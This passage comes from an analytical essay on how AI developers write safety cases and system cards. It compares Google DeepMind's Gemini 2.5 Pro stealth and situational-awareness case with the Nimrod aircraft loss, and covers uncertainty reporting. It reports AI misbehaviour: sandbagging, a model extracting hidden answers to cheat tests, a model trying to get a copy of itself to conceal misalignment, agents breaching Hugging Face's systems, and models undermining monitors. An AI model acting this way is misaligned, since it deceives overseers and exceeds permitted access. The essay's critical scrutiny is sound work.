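Two of the reviewers used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios to grade the test results on a five-step scale, from strong confirmation of a claim to disconfirmation. They didn't publish numbers, because the probabilities would have been very subjective and the tests overlapped.

| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for awareness |
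|---|---|---|
| The tests reflect the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability that matters in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The results are fairly good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably do what the tests required, but much weaker evidence that a deployed system built on it would lack stealth or awareness. The model might have failed because it was bad at planning or using tools, and a deployed system might get help from memory or other software that the tests left out.

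The tests also provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. The reviewers thought nine of the eleven awareness tests measured essentially the same ability, which leaves about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported Google's claim. When weighing the evidence, the reviewers treated two of the others as weak evidence about stealth either way, but they called the same two "weak evidence against" the claim in a counter-case, which they wrote to argue against the developer.

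Barrett and colleagues report that the exercise was valuable as a way of thinking but its outputs "were not directly useful". This seems too modest, because the ratings suggest what Google should do next. More tests of the same kind could strengthen the claim that the model does badly on them, but the broad claim would stay weak without evidence that the tests resemble deployment. However, the ratings are only two people's judgement, and no second team has repeated them.

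### Three counter-cases

The counter-cases argue that Google hadn't proved its conclusion, which is easier than arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

One objection is to the use of tests. Google had not ruled out sandbagging, and a model aware enough to sandbag would also have a reason to hide its awareness. The reviewers add that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a system that could cause severe harm. For such systems, engineers typically need to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. To rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. No developer could run that many, so the objection applies to behavioural testing as a method and doesn't help a reader tell a good set of tests from a bad one.

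The reviewers also criticize the safety case's reliance on human oversight. People get tired, learn to trust a system that is usually right, and can't read everything it produces. The reviewers' best evidence comes from Google's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Google's staff may also use AI to write the software that later monitors AI, in which case a misaligned model could weaken the checks on its successors.

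The last counter-case resembles Feakins and colleagues' complaint that AI safety cases depend too much on testing the finished product. Phuong and colleagues provide no evidence that Google controls changes to the model after testing, protects its testing software from tampering, or would maintain oversight under commercial pressure.

### What the document was for

Google DeepMind has a good defence against much of this. The review lists 20 defeaters, but according to the reviewers, Phuong and colleagues had already identified 10 of them. They called their pass thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and advised readers to take the human baselines "with a pinch of salt". They also released the tests so other researchers can run them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits the company for this and for its "high level of detail". The reviewers also praise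 the safety case as more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, and attribute its gaps to the state of the field.

But listing defeaters doesn't resolve them. Phuong and colleagues called their defeaters important but wrote that the safety case would hold in the near future. They didn't estimate the risks or explain why Google should accept them.

It is harder to say whether the reviewers used the right standard. They judged the safety case as a document that supports a decision to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether Google had used it that way or meant it as research. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card in apparent violation* (2025). The safety case was published in May, so it can't have informed the public before the launch, though Google later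 cited it in the model card. The reviewers noted that Google's Frontier Safety Framework described its approach to misalignment as exploratory, but they were reading version 3.0, which came out in September 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety*. In version 2.0, which was in force in May, Google DeepMind called its tests for this kind of reasoning an "initial approach", which also sounds tentative.

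By November, Google DeepMind was relying on this argument. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) repeated that a model would need both stealth and situational awareness, and said that Gemini 3 Pro had passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests. The report set no "explicit risk acceptance criteria" for these results. But outside testers had found that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in some limited circumstances. Google DeepMind replied that severe harm was very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and situational awareness.

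That reply depends on the argument being sound, so a strict review of the argument is fair, even if it was harsh on the original research paper. The reply also applies the argument more broadly. Phuong and colleagues wrote about a model working inside Google under Google's oversight, but the company was now discussing behaviour that could appear in "real agentic deployments". Outside customers may supervise a model much less closely than Google supervises its staff.

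The second statement in the argument has also become harder to defend. Phuong and colleagues expected it to hold for Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors within four months, and developers keep trying to improve situational awareness because it makes a model more useful. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three awareness tests that no other model had consistently solved. The company still judged the model to be below its alert threshold because it performed inconsistently on the other tests.

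All three tests are among the nine that the reviewers thought measured essentially the same ability. If they were right, Gemini 3.1 Pro probably has that ability and failed some of the other tests for other reasons. If Google was right to count the tests separately, the reviewers exaggerated the overlap. Either way, once a model has basic situational awareness, the argument depends entirely on the model's lack of stealth. The main support for requiring exceptional stealth is the short comparison with human employees.

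## Accidents and incidents that tested safety documents

An outside reviewer can find a gap in a safety document but often can't tell whether it hides a real danger, which an accident sometimes reveals. One of the most thoroughly investigated accidents destroyed a British military aircraft in 2006, the year after engineers and officials had finished its safety case.

### The fire hazard in the Nimrod safety case

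On 2 September 2006, the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 was on a mission over Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received a fire warning. They couldn't reach the affected part of the fuselage, which had no automatic extinguishers. About six minutes later the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called it "an accident waiting to happen" in his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

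*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so the full combination had existed for about 17 years before the fire.

The Nimrod safety case should have caught the fire hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case listed the fire hazard as H73. But according to the inquiry's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE hadn't assessed it properly and left it "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified.

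At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The ministry's team then rated H73 "Tolerable", although nobody had done the analysis that could have justified that rating. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The unresolved hazards were therefore in the documents, but the people approving the documents relied on what BAE told them at the meetings. This is a much worse version of the placement problem in system cards, because the Nimrod's reviewers missed that a large part of the work hadn't been done, while a reader who stops at the executive summary of Anthropic's June card misses a qualification.

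Some of the hazard ratings were also wrong. In the safety case, the engineers called a fuel leak "improbable" and estimated that a coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* compares this with the inquiry's figures of 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006. If the estimate was for a whole aircraft, 26 leaks a year would have required about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night. If it was for each coupling, the gap would be much smaller, but the Authority still calls the estimate far too optimistic. Nobody had asked the people who repaired the leaks, who could have corrected it.

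The most likely route to the fire was missing from the list of hazards. During refuelling, a valve could blow fuel out of the aircraft, and the fuel could run back along the outside and re-enter through joints further aft. The Authority notes that this had already happened in service. Rating the listed hazards more carefully would not have revealed the omission. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby want the claim that a list is complete to be a separate step that critics can challenge.

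### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave blamed much of this on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already believes an aircraft is safe, its safety analysis seems like paperwork and an unfinished hazard assessment seems like an administrative delay.

Thirty years of flying without losing an aircraft to this kind of fire is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet had a 2% chance of such a loss each year. It would still have a 55% chance of getting through 30 years without one. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, that chance would be 97%. The safe record is less than twice as likely at the lower risk, so it does little to distinguish a fairly dangerous aircraft from a very safe one. METR's reliance on a few months of uneventful public use to judge Claude Opus 4.6 has the same weakness, though it is more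 reasonable for harms that would show up quickly.

The Nimrod had also had more safety problems than people assumed. Besides the leaks, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

An official review of the fleet had given an earlier warning in 1998. According to *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's report, the reviewers described falling staff numbers and experience, and the pressure of keeping an old aircraft flying with fewer resources. Their concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft then had to cut its costs by 20%, and Haddon-Cave found that this distracted the project's leaders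 from the safety case.

He concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the crash. That is plausible, but he states it with more certainty than anyone could have. A good safety case would have identified the fire risk, but the organisation would still have had to spend money on fixing it, and it had already dismissed one warning. George Baber, who led the ministry's team, accepted part of the criticism. Army Technology reported that he told the inquest his team had made mistakes in a hazard assessment that could have found the fault.

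H73 looks obvious in hindsight, although before the crash it was one of many open hazards. But the main criticisms of the safety case don't depend on hindsight, because anyone could have counted the unclassified hazards in 2005 or asked QinetiQ whether it had read the reports. We can't tell from this one case how common safety cases this poor are, because those for aircraft that haven't crashed rarely get a two-year inquiry.

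### Why Haddon-Cave proposed "risk cases"

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable tools" but repeats his recommendation to rename them "risk cases". The new name was meant to remind people that they "are about managing risk, not assuming safety". He had found that authors tended to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of examining what might make it unsafe, so their safety cases became self-fulfilling prophecies.

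The change affects how an author treats an unresolved hazard. Someone whose job is to show that an aircraft is safe will see the hazard as an obstacle to finishing the document, while someone whose job is to describe the risks will see it as one of the main findings. Haddon-Cave drew partly on John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, who thought a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and identify where more work is needed.

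He also recommended shorter documents, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Staff at the Nimrod's home base hadn't known that its safety case existed, and the full version was available on only one terminal, at a BAE site. AI developers already write their system cards in-house. They also have staff who use the models every day, and Anthropic was right to survey its own about Opus 4.6, even though the survey had faults.

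The Military Aviation Authority, which Haddon-Cave credits with carrying out the reforms, still calls its documents safety cases instead of using the new name. It also acknowledges in its manual that they were too often just stores of evidence, with no argument connecting the evidence to the claim of safety.

Kelly calls another common failure the "apologetic safety case". Engineers write one after finishing the design, when changing it would be expensive, so they collect whatever evidence exists and explain why each fault is acceptable. The term fits system cards well, because a system card also comes after the developer has spent most of the money. Some of the card's explanations will be correct, but a reader should ask whether the developer would have delayed the release if it hadn't found an explanation.

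### Leveson's case against safety cases, and Wilkinson's reply

Nancy Leveson, a professor of safety engineering, thinks the problem is in the method itself. She advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, when many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, her first objection is confirmation bias, which she thinks leads to incorrect safety cases. She says most of the published ones she has seen were incorrect.

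Leveson would instead have a regulator specify the process. In a second post, she argues that confirmation bias doesn't arise when a company has to follow set steps, because the company doesn't choose what information to submit. This is partly right. If a regulator had chosen the biology tests for frontier models, Anthropic couldn't have dropped and revived LAB-Bench as it did. But someone still has to interpret the results. The Nimrod's managers had a procedure for rating hazards, and they used it to rate H73 as tolerable.

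*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case without confirmation bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible.

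Leveson had also written that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, "have experienced much higher accident rates". In a review of her paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Peter Wilkinson objects that she gives no source and that published North Sea figures don't support the claim.

Wilkinson is right that a claim like this needs a source. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after Britain began requiring safety cases offshore, so they can't show whether accidents fell when the rules changed. He accepts that there have been few rigorous studies. Major accidents are rare, safety cases are only one of many influences on them, and nobody can observe the accidents that a safety case prevented. His best evidence is a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies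 identify and control hazards. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and a company can feel that it understands its hazards better without having fewer accidents.

Wilkinson also thinks Leveson relies too heavily on the Nimrod, which he considers a seriously flawed example. The danger in this defence is that if every failure counts as a flawed example, no accident can count against the method. Wilkinson partly avoids this problem by making success depend on rigorous challenge of each safety case. He agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias, and says it is why British and Australian offshore regulators put so much emphasis on such challenge. He helped to develop both systems, so he knows them well but isn't a neutral judge of them.

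By Wilkinson's standard, AI safety cases are missing an essential part. METR could review Anthropic's reports only on terms the company agreed to, and Google DeepMind's reviewers couldn't demand missing evidence. Appointing a reviewer also isn't enough. In the Nimrod case, QinetiQ was the independent adviser but didn't read the documents it was supposed to review.

### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

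In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, and cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. The wording in its documents changed as follows:

| Anthropic document, 2026 | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|
| June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, page 16 | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
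| The same card, executive summary | "low" |
| August Risk Report | "low", raised from "very low" |
| September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |
| September card for Opus 5.5 | "low", citing the August report |

The incidents didn't contradict the earlier rating, which was about the probability of a catastrophe, because no catastrophe occurred. Even one catastrophe could not have proved that the probability had been high, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

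But Anthropic had a good reason to change the rating without waiting for a catastrophe. A company's risk estimate can rise simply because the company has become less sure of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company is 90% sure the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it has misunderstood its models and the true figure is 1 in 100. Its overall estimate should be about 0.11%. If incidents then raise the chance of a misunderstanding to 30%, the estimate nearly triples, to about 0.31%, although the company still hasn't learned which figure is correct.

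The June executive summary is the odd entry in the table, because Anthropic already called the risk "low" there. Someone who read only the summaries might not have noticed any change by September. Anthropic may have used the word loosely in June, or it may already have been undecided between the two ratings. Either way, the distinction between "very low" and "low" can't have been very precise if the same card contained both, so it is hard to tell how much the incidents changed the company's view.

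The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 presents the change much more clearly. Anthropic raised its estimate in response to the warning, whereas the Nimrod's managers still treated the fire risk as tolerable after a duct ruptured in 2004. A new estimate doesn't make the models safer, and readers also need to know which parts of the earlier argument the incidents weakened and what Anthropic did to repair them.

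### OpenAI's documents before and after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach would contradict an earlier system card only if the card made a specific claim that the breach disproved, such as that the agents lacked the skill for a real attack or couldn't reach outside systems.

The "lower bound" in OpenAI's o3 card concerned much older models, and a successful attack can't contradict a lower bound. The breach also didn't prove anything false in the Frontier Governance Framework, announced two months earlier, because that document covered internal models only in some cases.

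The breach is therefore better evidence of a gap in coverage than of a false statement. A system card mainly supports a decision to release a model, but an agent can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it. A card could be accurate about the released model yet offer no assurance about training and testing. Readers might not notice this gap, because a long chapter on dangerous capabilities looks like an assessment of the developer's whole operation.

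OpenAI's later documents address this gap more directly. Its September guidelines cover training runs, and its November card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol has a section near the front on use inside the company. Both came after the breach, though the card's layout may have had other causes.

The dissenting report that the September guidelines require is a better check than QinetiQ's signature, because it is very hard to criticize a document usefully without reading it.

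## Ways of presenting results that show their limits

A developer can show a result's limits before the test, by writing down which score would change its mind, or afterward, through how it reports the score and what it prints alongside. These methods expose different weaknesses, and there is little research on how readers react to any of them except stating uncertainty.

### Saying beforehand what would change the conclusion

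When developers write down a threshold before a test, outsiders can see which results would count against the model, even if they think the threshold is too high.

Setting a cutoff in advance also makes a score harder to dismiss. Anthropic could easily have called Opus 4.6's 0.61 on one suite of research tasks low if it hadn't already set the cutoff at 0.6.

STREAM asks for this information, but few developers seem to publish such a plan before testing, a practice known as preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered public results from 635 benchmarks and recorded no link to a preregistered plan for any of them. This probably understates how common preregistration is, because the paper's sources mostly record benchmark scores and descriptions.

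A developer can also say when a conclusion will expire, for example after further training or when people start using the model in a new way. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found no explicit expiry conditions in any of 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor's findings should lapse automatically once their key assumptions stop holding, which it says can happen within days or weeks.

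Preset thresholds work less well for things nobody knows how to measure. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models only to do well on those tests. If so, a dangerous model could pass any threshold the developer had announced.

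### 12 of 40 tasks, and 0 of 20

Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 hacking tasks, and the developer's threshold is 40%. The score of 30% looks safe. But the 40 tasks are only a sample of the similar tasks the testers could have set, and the model might have done better on another 40. A 95% Wilson interval allows for this. It contains every true success rate *p* that satisfies:

|0.30 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 40)

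The interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so it includes the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 40% would solve 12 or fewer of the tasks about 13% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the model is below the threshold.

Suppose another model solves 0 of 20 tasks. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of failing all 20 is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%, which is therefore the one-sided 95% upper bound. At that rate, the model would have about a 78% chance of solving at least one of ten similar tasks.

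More tasks would narrow the range, even with the same scores:

| Invented result | Score | 95% interval or upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 40 | 30% | 18% to 45% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 39.6% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | Up to 14% |
| 0 of 59 | 0% | Up to 5% |

These calculations treat the tasks as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if many tasks are alike. Neither interval accounts for poor elicitation or for tasks that are weak proxies for the ability they are meant to measure. An interval around Meta's original hacking score of 5% would have done little to show that better elicitation could raise the score to 100%.

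A developer might summarise the first example like this:

> The model scored 30% on our hacking tests, below our 40% threshold, and therefore lacks dangerous hacking ability.

A more accurate version would be:

> The model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks (30%, with a 95% interval of 18% to 45%), so we can't tell from this test whether its true success rate is below our 40% threshold. The interval doesn't account for how much better prompts and tools could raise the score, or for differences between these tasks and real attacks. Our decision to release the model depends mainly on the filters that block hacking requests, and we will reconsider it if outside testers get past them.

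This version is longer and less reassuring, but the evidence did not support the first. To make a firmer claim, the developer can run more tasks.

Reporting the interval before the score makes the interval harder to miss. METR did this for the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR first gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes, then its best single estimate of 162 minutes.

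### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

An interval calculated under one scoring rule doesn't show what the result would be under another. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

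METR published the results of three ways of handling these attempts:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, with those attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The standard method's interval excludes both other estimates. A reader who saw only the first row would reasonably think 40 hours was close to the upper limit. The choice of method also affects how the model compares with its competitors. At 11.3 hours, it is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out.

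Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make the model look too weak, because it might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR concluded that none of the three resulting figures was a robust measurement of what the model could do.

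Showing the result under different scoring rules was more useful than publishing the standard figure with a footnote about cheating, because readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. The same approach would be sensible for any dangerous-capability test in which the scoring rule, including how many attempts the model gets, could change the conclusion.

### Naming the evidence that a conclusion depends on

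METR still concluded that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. The time horizons couldn't support these conclusions, so METR said it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A critic of the conclusions should therefore question those scores and the trend instead of arguing over whether 11 or 71 hours is correct.

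A later METR report on Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives reason to question the trend. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. This doesn't show that METR was wrong about Sol, which is another company's model. But if readers are told that a conclusion depends on a trend, they know to revisit the conclusion when the trend changes.

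Stating which evidence a conclusion depends on most has already helped reviewers. Anthropic said that its judgement of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on the staff survey, so METR could concentrate on the survey's faults without first working out which evidence mattered most.

### Putting doubts next to the claims they affect

A developer can list the defeaters for each claim beside it, together with its answer to each one. For the model that solved 12 of 40 tasks, an invented list might look like this:

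| Defeater | Developer's answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Better tools would raise the score | An outside team tried for a week and reached 33% | Partly answered |
| The model held back | Fine-tuning on correct solutions didn't change the score | Mostly answered |
| Real attacks differ from these tasks | None yet | Open |

The last column matters because a developer can list a doubt without resolving it, as Google DeepMind did in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

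Staufer and colleagues found that 18 of the 20 evaluation reports they reviewed discussed limitations, but usually in general terms rather than in relation to particular choices of method. Only 12 discussed their assumptions, and none got full marks for doing so. A general section on limitations doesn't tell the reader which claims the limitations undermine.

In its report on Sol, METR found it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR added that it could become *more* worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

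That warning is useful, but if good behaviour might be a bad sign, readers also need to know what a truly well-behaved model would look like. METR said ordinary testing before release can't settle this, and that testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

No experiment has tested whether a list of defeaters improves readers' judgements of a safety document. The closest evidence is a study by Brenner and colleagues, in which students became less biased after just considering how strong the other side's arguments might be.

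### Publishing dissent, outside reviews and earlier versions

A developer can also publish the views of people who disagree with it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both judgements could be right, because a model can cross a warning threshold without making a catastrophe likely. The review shows readers that METR's agreement about the risk did not extend to the threshold.

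A review's value depends on its terms, so the reviewer should state them at the top. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that their October review for METR was relatively lightweight and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

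For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the missing material. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of what might slow down AI research, and quotes METR as saying that the redactions included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those findings, but they know something important is missing, which they wouldn't have known from an ordinary summary.

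OpenAI had more control over METR's report on Sol. Its communications and legal staff had to approve the text, although METR understood informally that they were checking only for confidential information. METR didn't change its conclusions or tone because of this review, but it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, so the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

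Publishing internal dissent would give readers an opposing argument from someone who knows what the company left out. OpenAI's September guidelines already require a dissenting report on each safety case. But staff might criticise their employer less bluntly if they knew the public would read the report, which could make it less useful as an internal check.

Developers should also keep earlier versions available. Readers can see from the list of changes in Anthropic's June card that the company altered a safeguard after release, but they would need the original text to judge whether Simula's criticism of it was fair.

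The evidence that reviews improve documents comes from individual cases. For example, METR's questions led to a correction in Anthropic's pilot report. Such cases don't show that readers of a published review judge the model more accurately.

### Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards

Researchers have proposed standard formats that would make several of these practices routine. Audit Cards are for evaluators, and Evaluation Cards collect results that others have published.

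| | Audit Cards (2025) | Evaluation Cards (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A checklist, used separately or inside a system card | An online tool that combines existing databases |
| Main fields | Justifications, assumptions and limitations; who the auditors are, what they test and how; their access, selection and pay; outside review | Model, benchmark, metric and test settings; warnings about missing settings, thin documentation, who reported the score and conflicting scores |
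| Intended readers | Developers, auditors, regulators and the public | Researchers in one view; policymakers and other non-specialists in another |
| Contact with users | Interviews with 10 experts about reporting | Interviews that included questions about using the tool |

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 0 to 2 on each part of the Audit Card, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and lowest on how the auditors were chosen and paid (0.15), where every METR and UK AISI report in the sample scored zero. METR now begins its reviews with a note on the developer's rights over the text, which provides some of the missing information.

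The experts interviewed said that policymakers have little time or technical background and read these reports only at a high level, while other auditors use them more. A longer checklist won't help a policymaker who reads only the summary, and some of the experts wanted different priorities for different readers.

Evaluation Cards try to solve this with two views of the same record. A researcher sees which settings are missing, while a policymaker sees a plain statement that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. The cards also show conflicting scores together. For example, three organisations reported scores from 84.7% to 98.9% for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500.

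Some of the tool's overall figures are weaker evidence about developers than they seem. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has 10.7% of the documentation in their 28-field scheme, but only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the database that supplies much of this information. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description scored 93% and the others 11%. The low median therefore probably reflects gaps in the database as well as poor documentation. In a check, the software also identified benchmarks correctly only 77.4% of the time, so some of the conflicts it finds may come from comparing different tests.

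By design, the tool doesn't assess whether a score is good enough for safety. For the invented hacking test, it could show the 30% score and any missing settings, but not whether 40% was a sensible threshold.

Neither format has had a proper trial with readers. Reuel and colleagues asked interviewees (12 in some parts of the paper, 10 in others) to explore their tool and say what was useful or unclear. The feedback was mostly positive, but the researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks and plan further usability testing. It would be more informative to give two groups the same results, one with a card and one without, and compare how many of the weaknesses each group noticed.

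### Does admitting uncertainty make people trust a number less?

Developers might worry that candour will make them look incompetent. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. Some saw only an estimate, others also saw a numerical range, and the rest read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Higher ratings mean more trust:

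| Version of the text | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| With a numerical range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| With a statement in words | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range made no statistically significant difference, but the vague statement lowered both kinds of trust. Across all four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, and statements in words reduced it by 0.55. The researchers then put a range in a real BBC News article about unemployment and found no detectable effect on 1,531 readers' trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

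Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which tested COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people in 12 countries. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but had no significant effect on trust in its source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in both. Neither format increased trust, so a developer shouldn't expect readers to trust its results more because it discloses uncertainty.

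Earlier research was less encouraging. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a study of environmental risks in which about a third of people thought giving a range made the government seem less competent. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust. *Broad Medical Uncertainty and the ethical obligation for openness* also cites evidence that ranges can reduce understanding and make their source less credible. The newer experiments are much larger, but a minority of people could still react badly even if the average effect is near zero.

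In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues also found that halving or doubling the width of a range hardly changed how uncertain readers thought the number was. That is a serious problem for safety results, because an interval of 18% to 45% has very different implications from one of 28% to 32%. Developers should therefore say in words when an interval includes the threshold. Calling a figure "estimated" isn't enough, since that word didn't make readers in the later experiments see the figure as less certain.

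The experiments mostly used official statistics, so their findings may not apply to AI developers, which have a commercial interest in how people read their results. Readers might see a range from such a company as a sign of honesty or as an attempt to avoid a clear answer. Trust is also the wrong measure of success for a weak safety claim, because readers should be less confident that a model is below the danger threshold if its interval includes that threshold. The experiments measured how people felt about a number and its source, but not whether they drew better conclusions from it.

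### Longer documents, dangerous details and box-ticking

Reporting intervals, doubts and outside reviews adds text to documents that are already too long for most readers. Even Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards regularly, wrote that he tried to skip the parts of OpenAI's November card that looked as expected. An important caveat could easily be in one of those parts. Developers can keep the main text shorter by qualifying only the few claims that a release decision depends on and moving routine results to an appendix.

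Some details are dangerous to publish. A full list of doubts about a biological safeguard could help an attacker get around it, and example questions could reveal how to make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues propose that the public get a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, get the full report. This is reasonable, but a company could use secrecy to hide embarrassing results. An outside reviewer who has read the full text should therefore say whether the missing parts affect the conclusion, as METR did in November.

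Staff can also fill in a checklist without thinking about it. Reuel and colleagues note that manual forms take a lot of effort and are not widely used, which is why their tool gathers most of its information automatically. But software can only collect reasoning that somebody has already published. Reuel and colleagues also warn of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as evidence of a good test.

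Audit Cards have this weakness too. An evaluator who reports having had no outside review and explains why can get full marks for that item. This is fair as a measure of disclosure, but someone still has to judge whether the reason is good.

More specific questions would make thoughtless answers easier to spot. Staff can answer a question about limitations by copying last year's paragraph, but if a form asks which score would have stopped the release, they have to give a number or leave an obvious blank.
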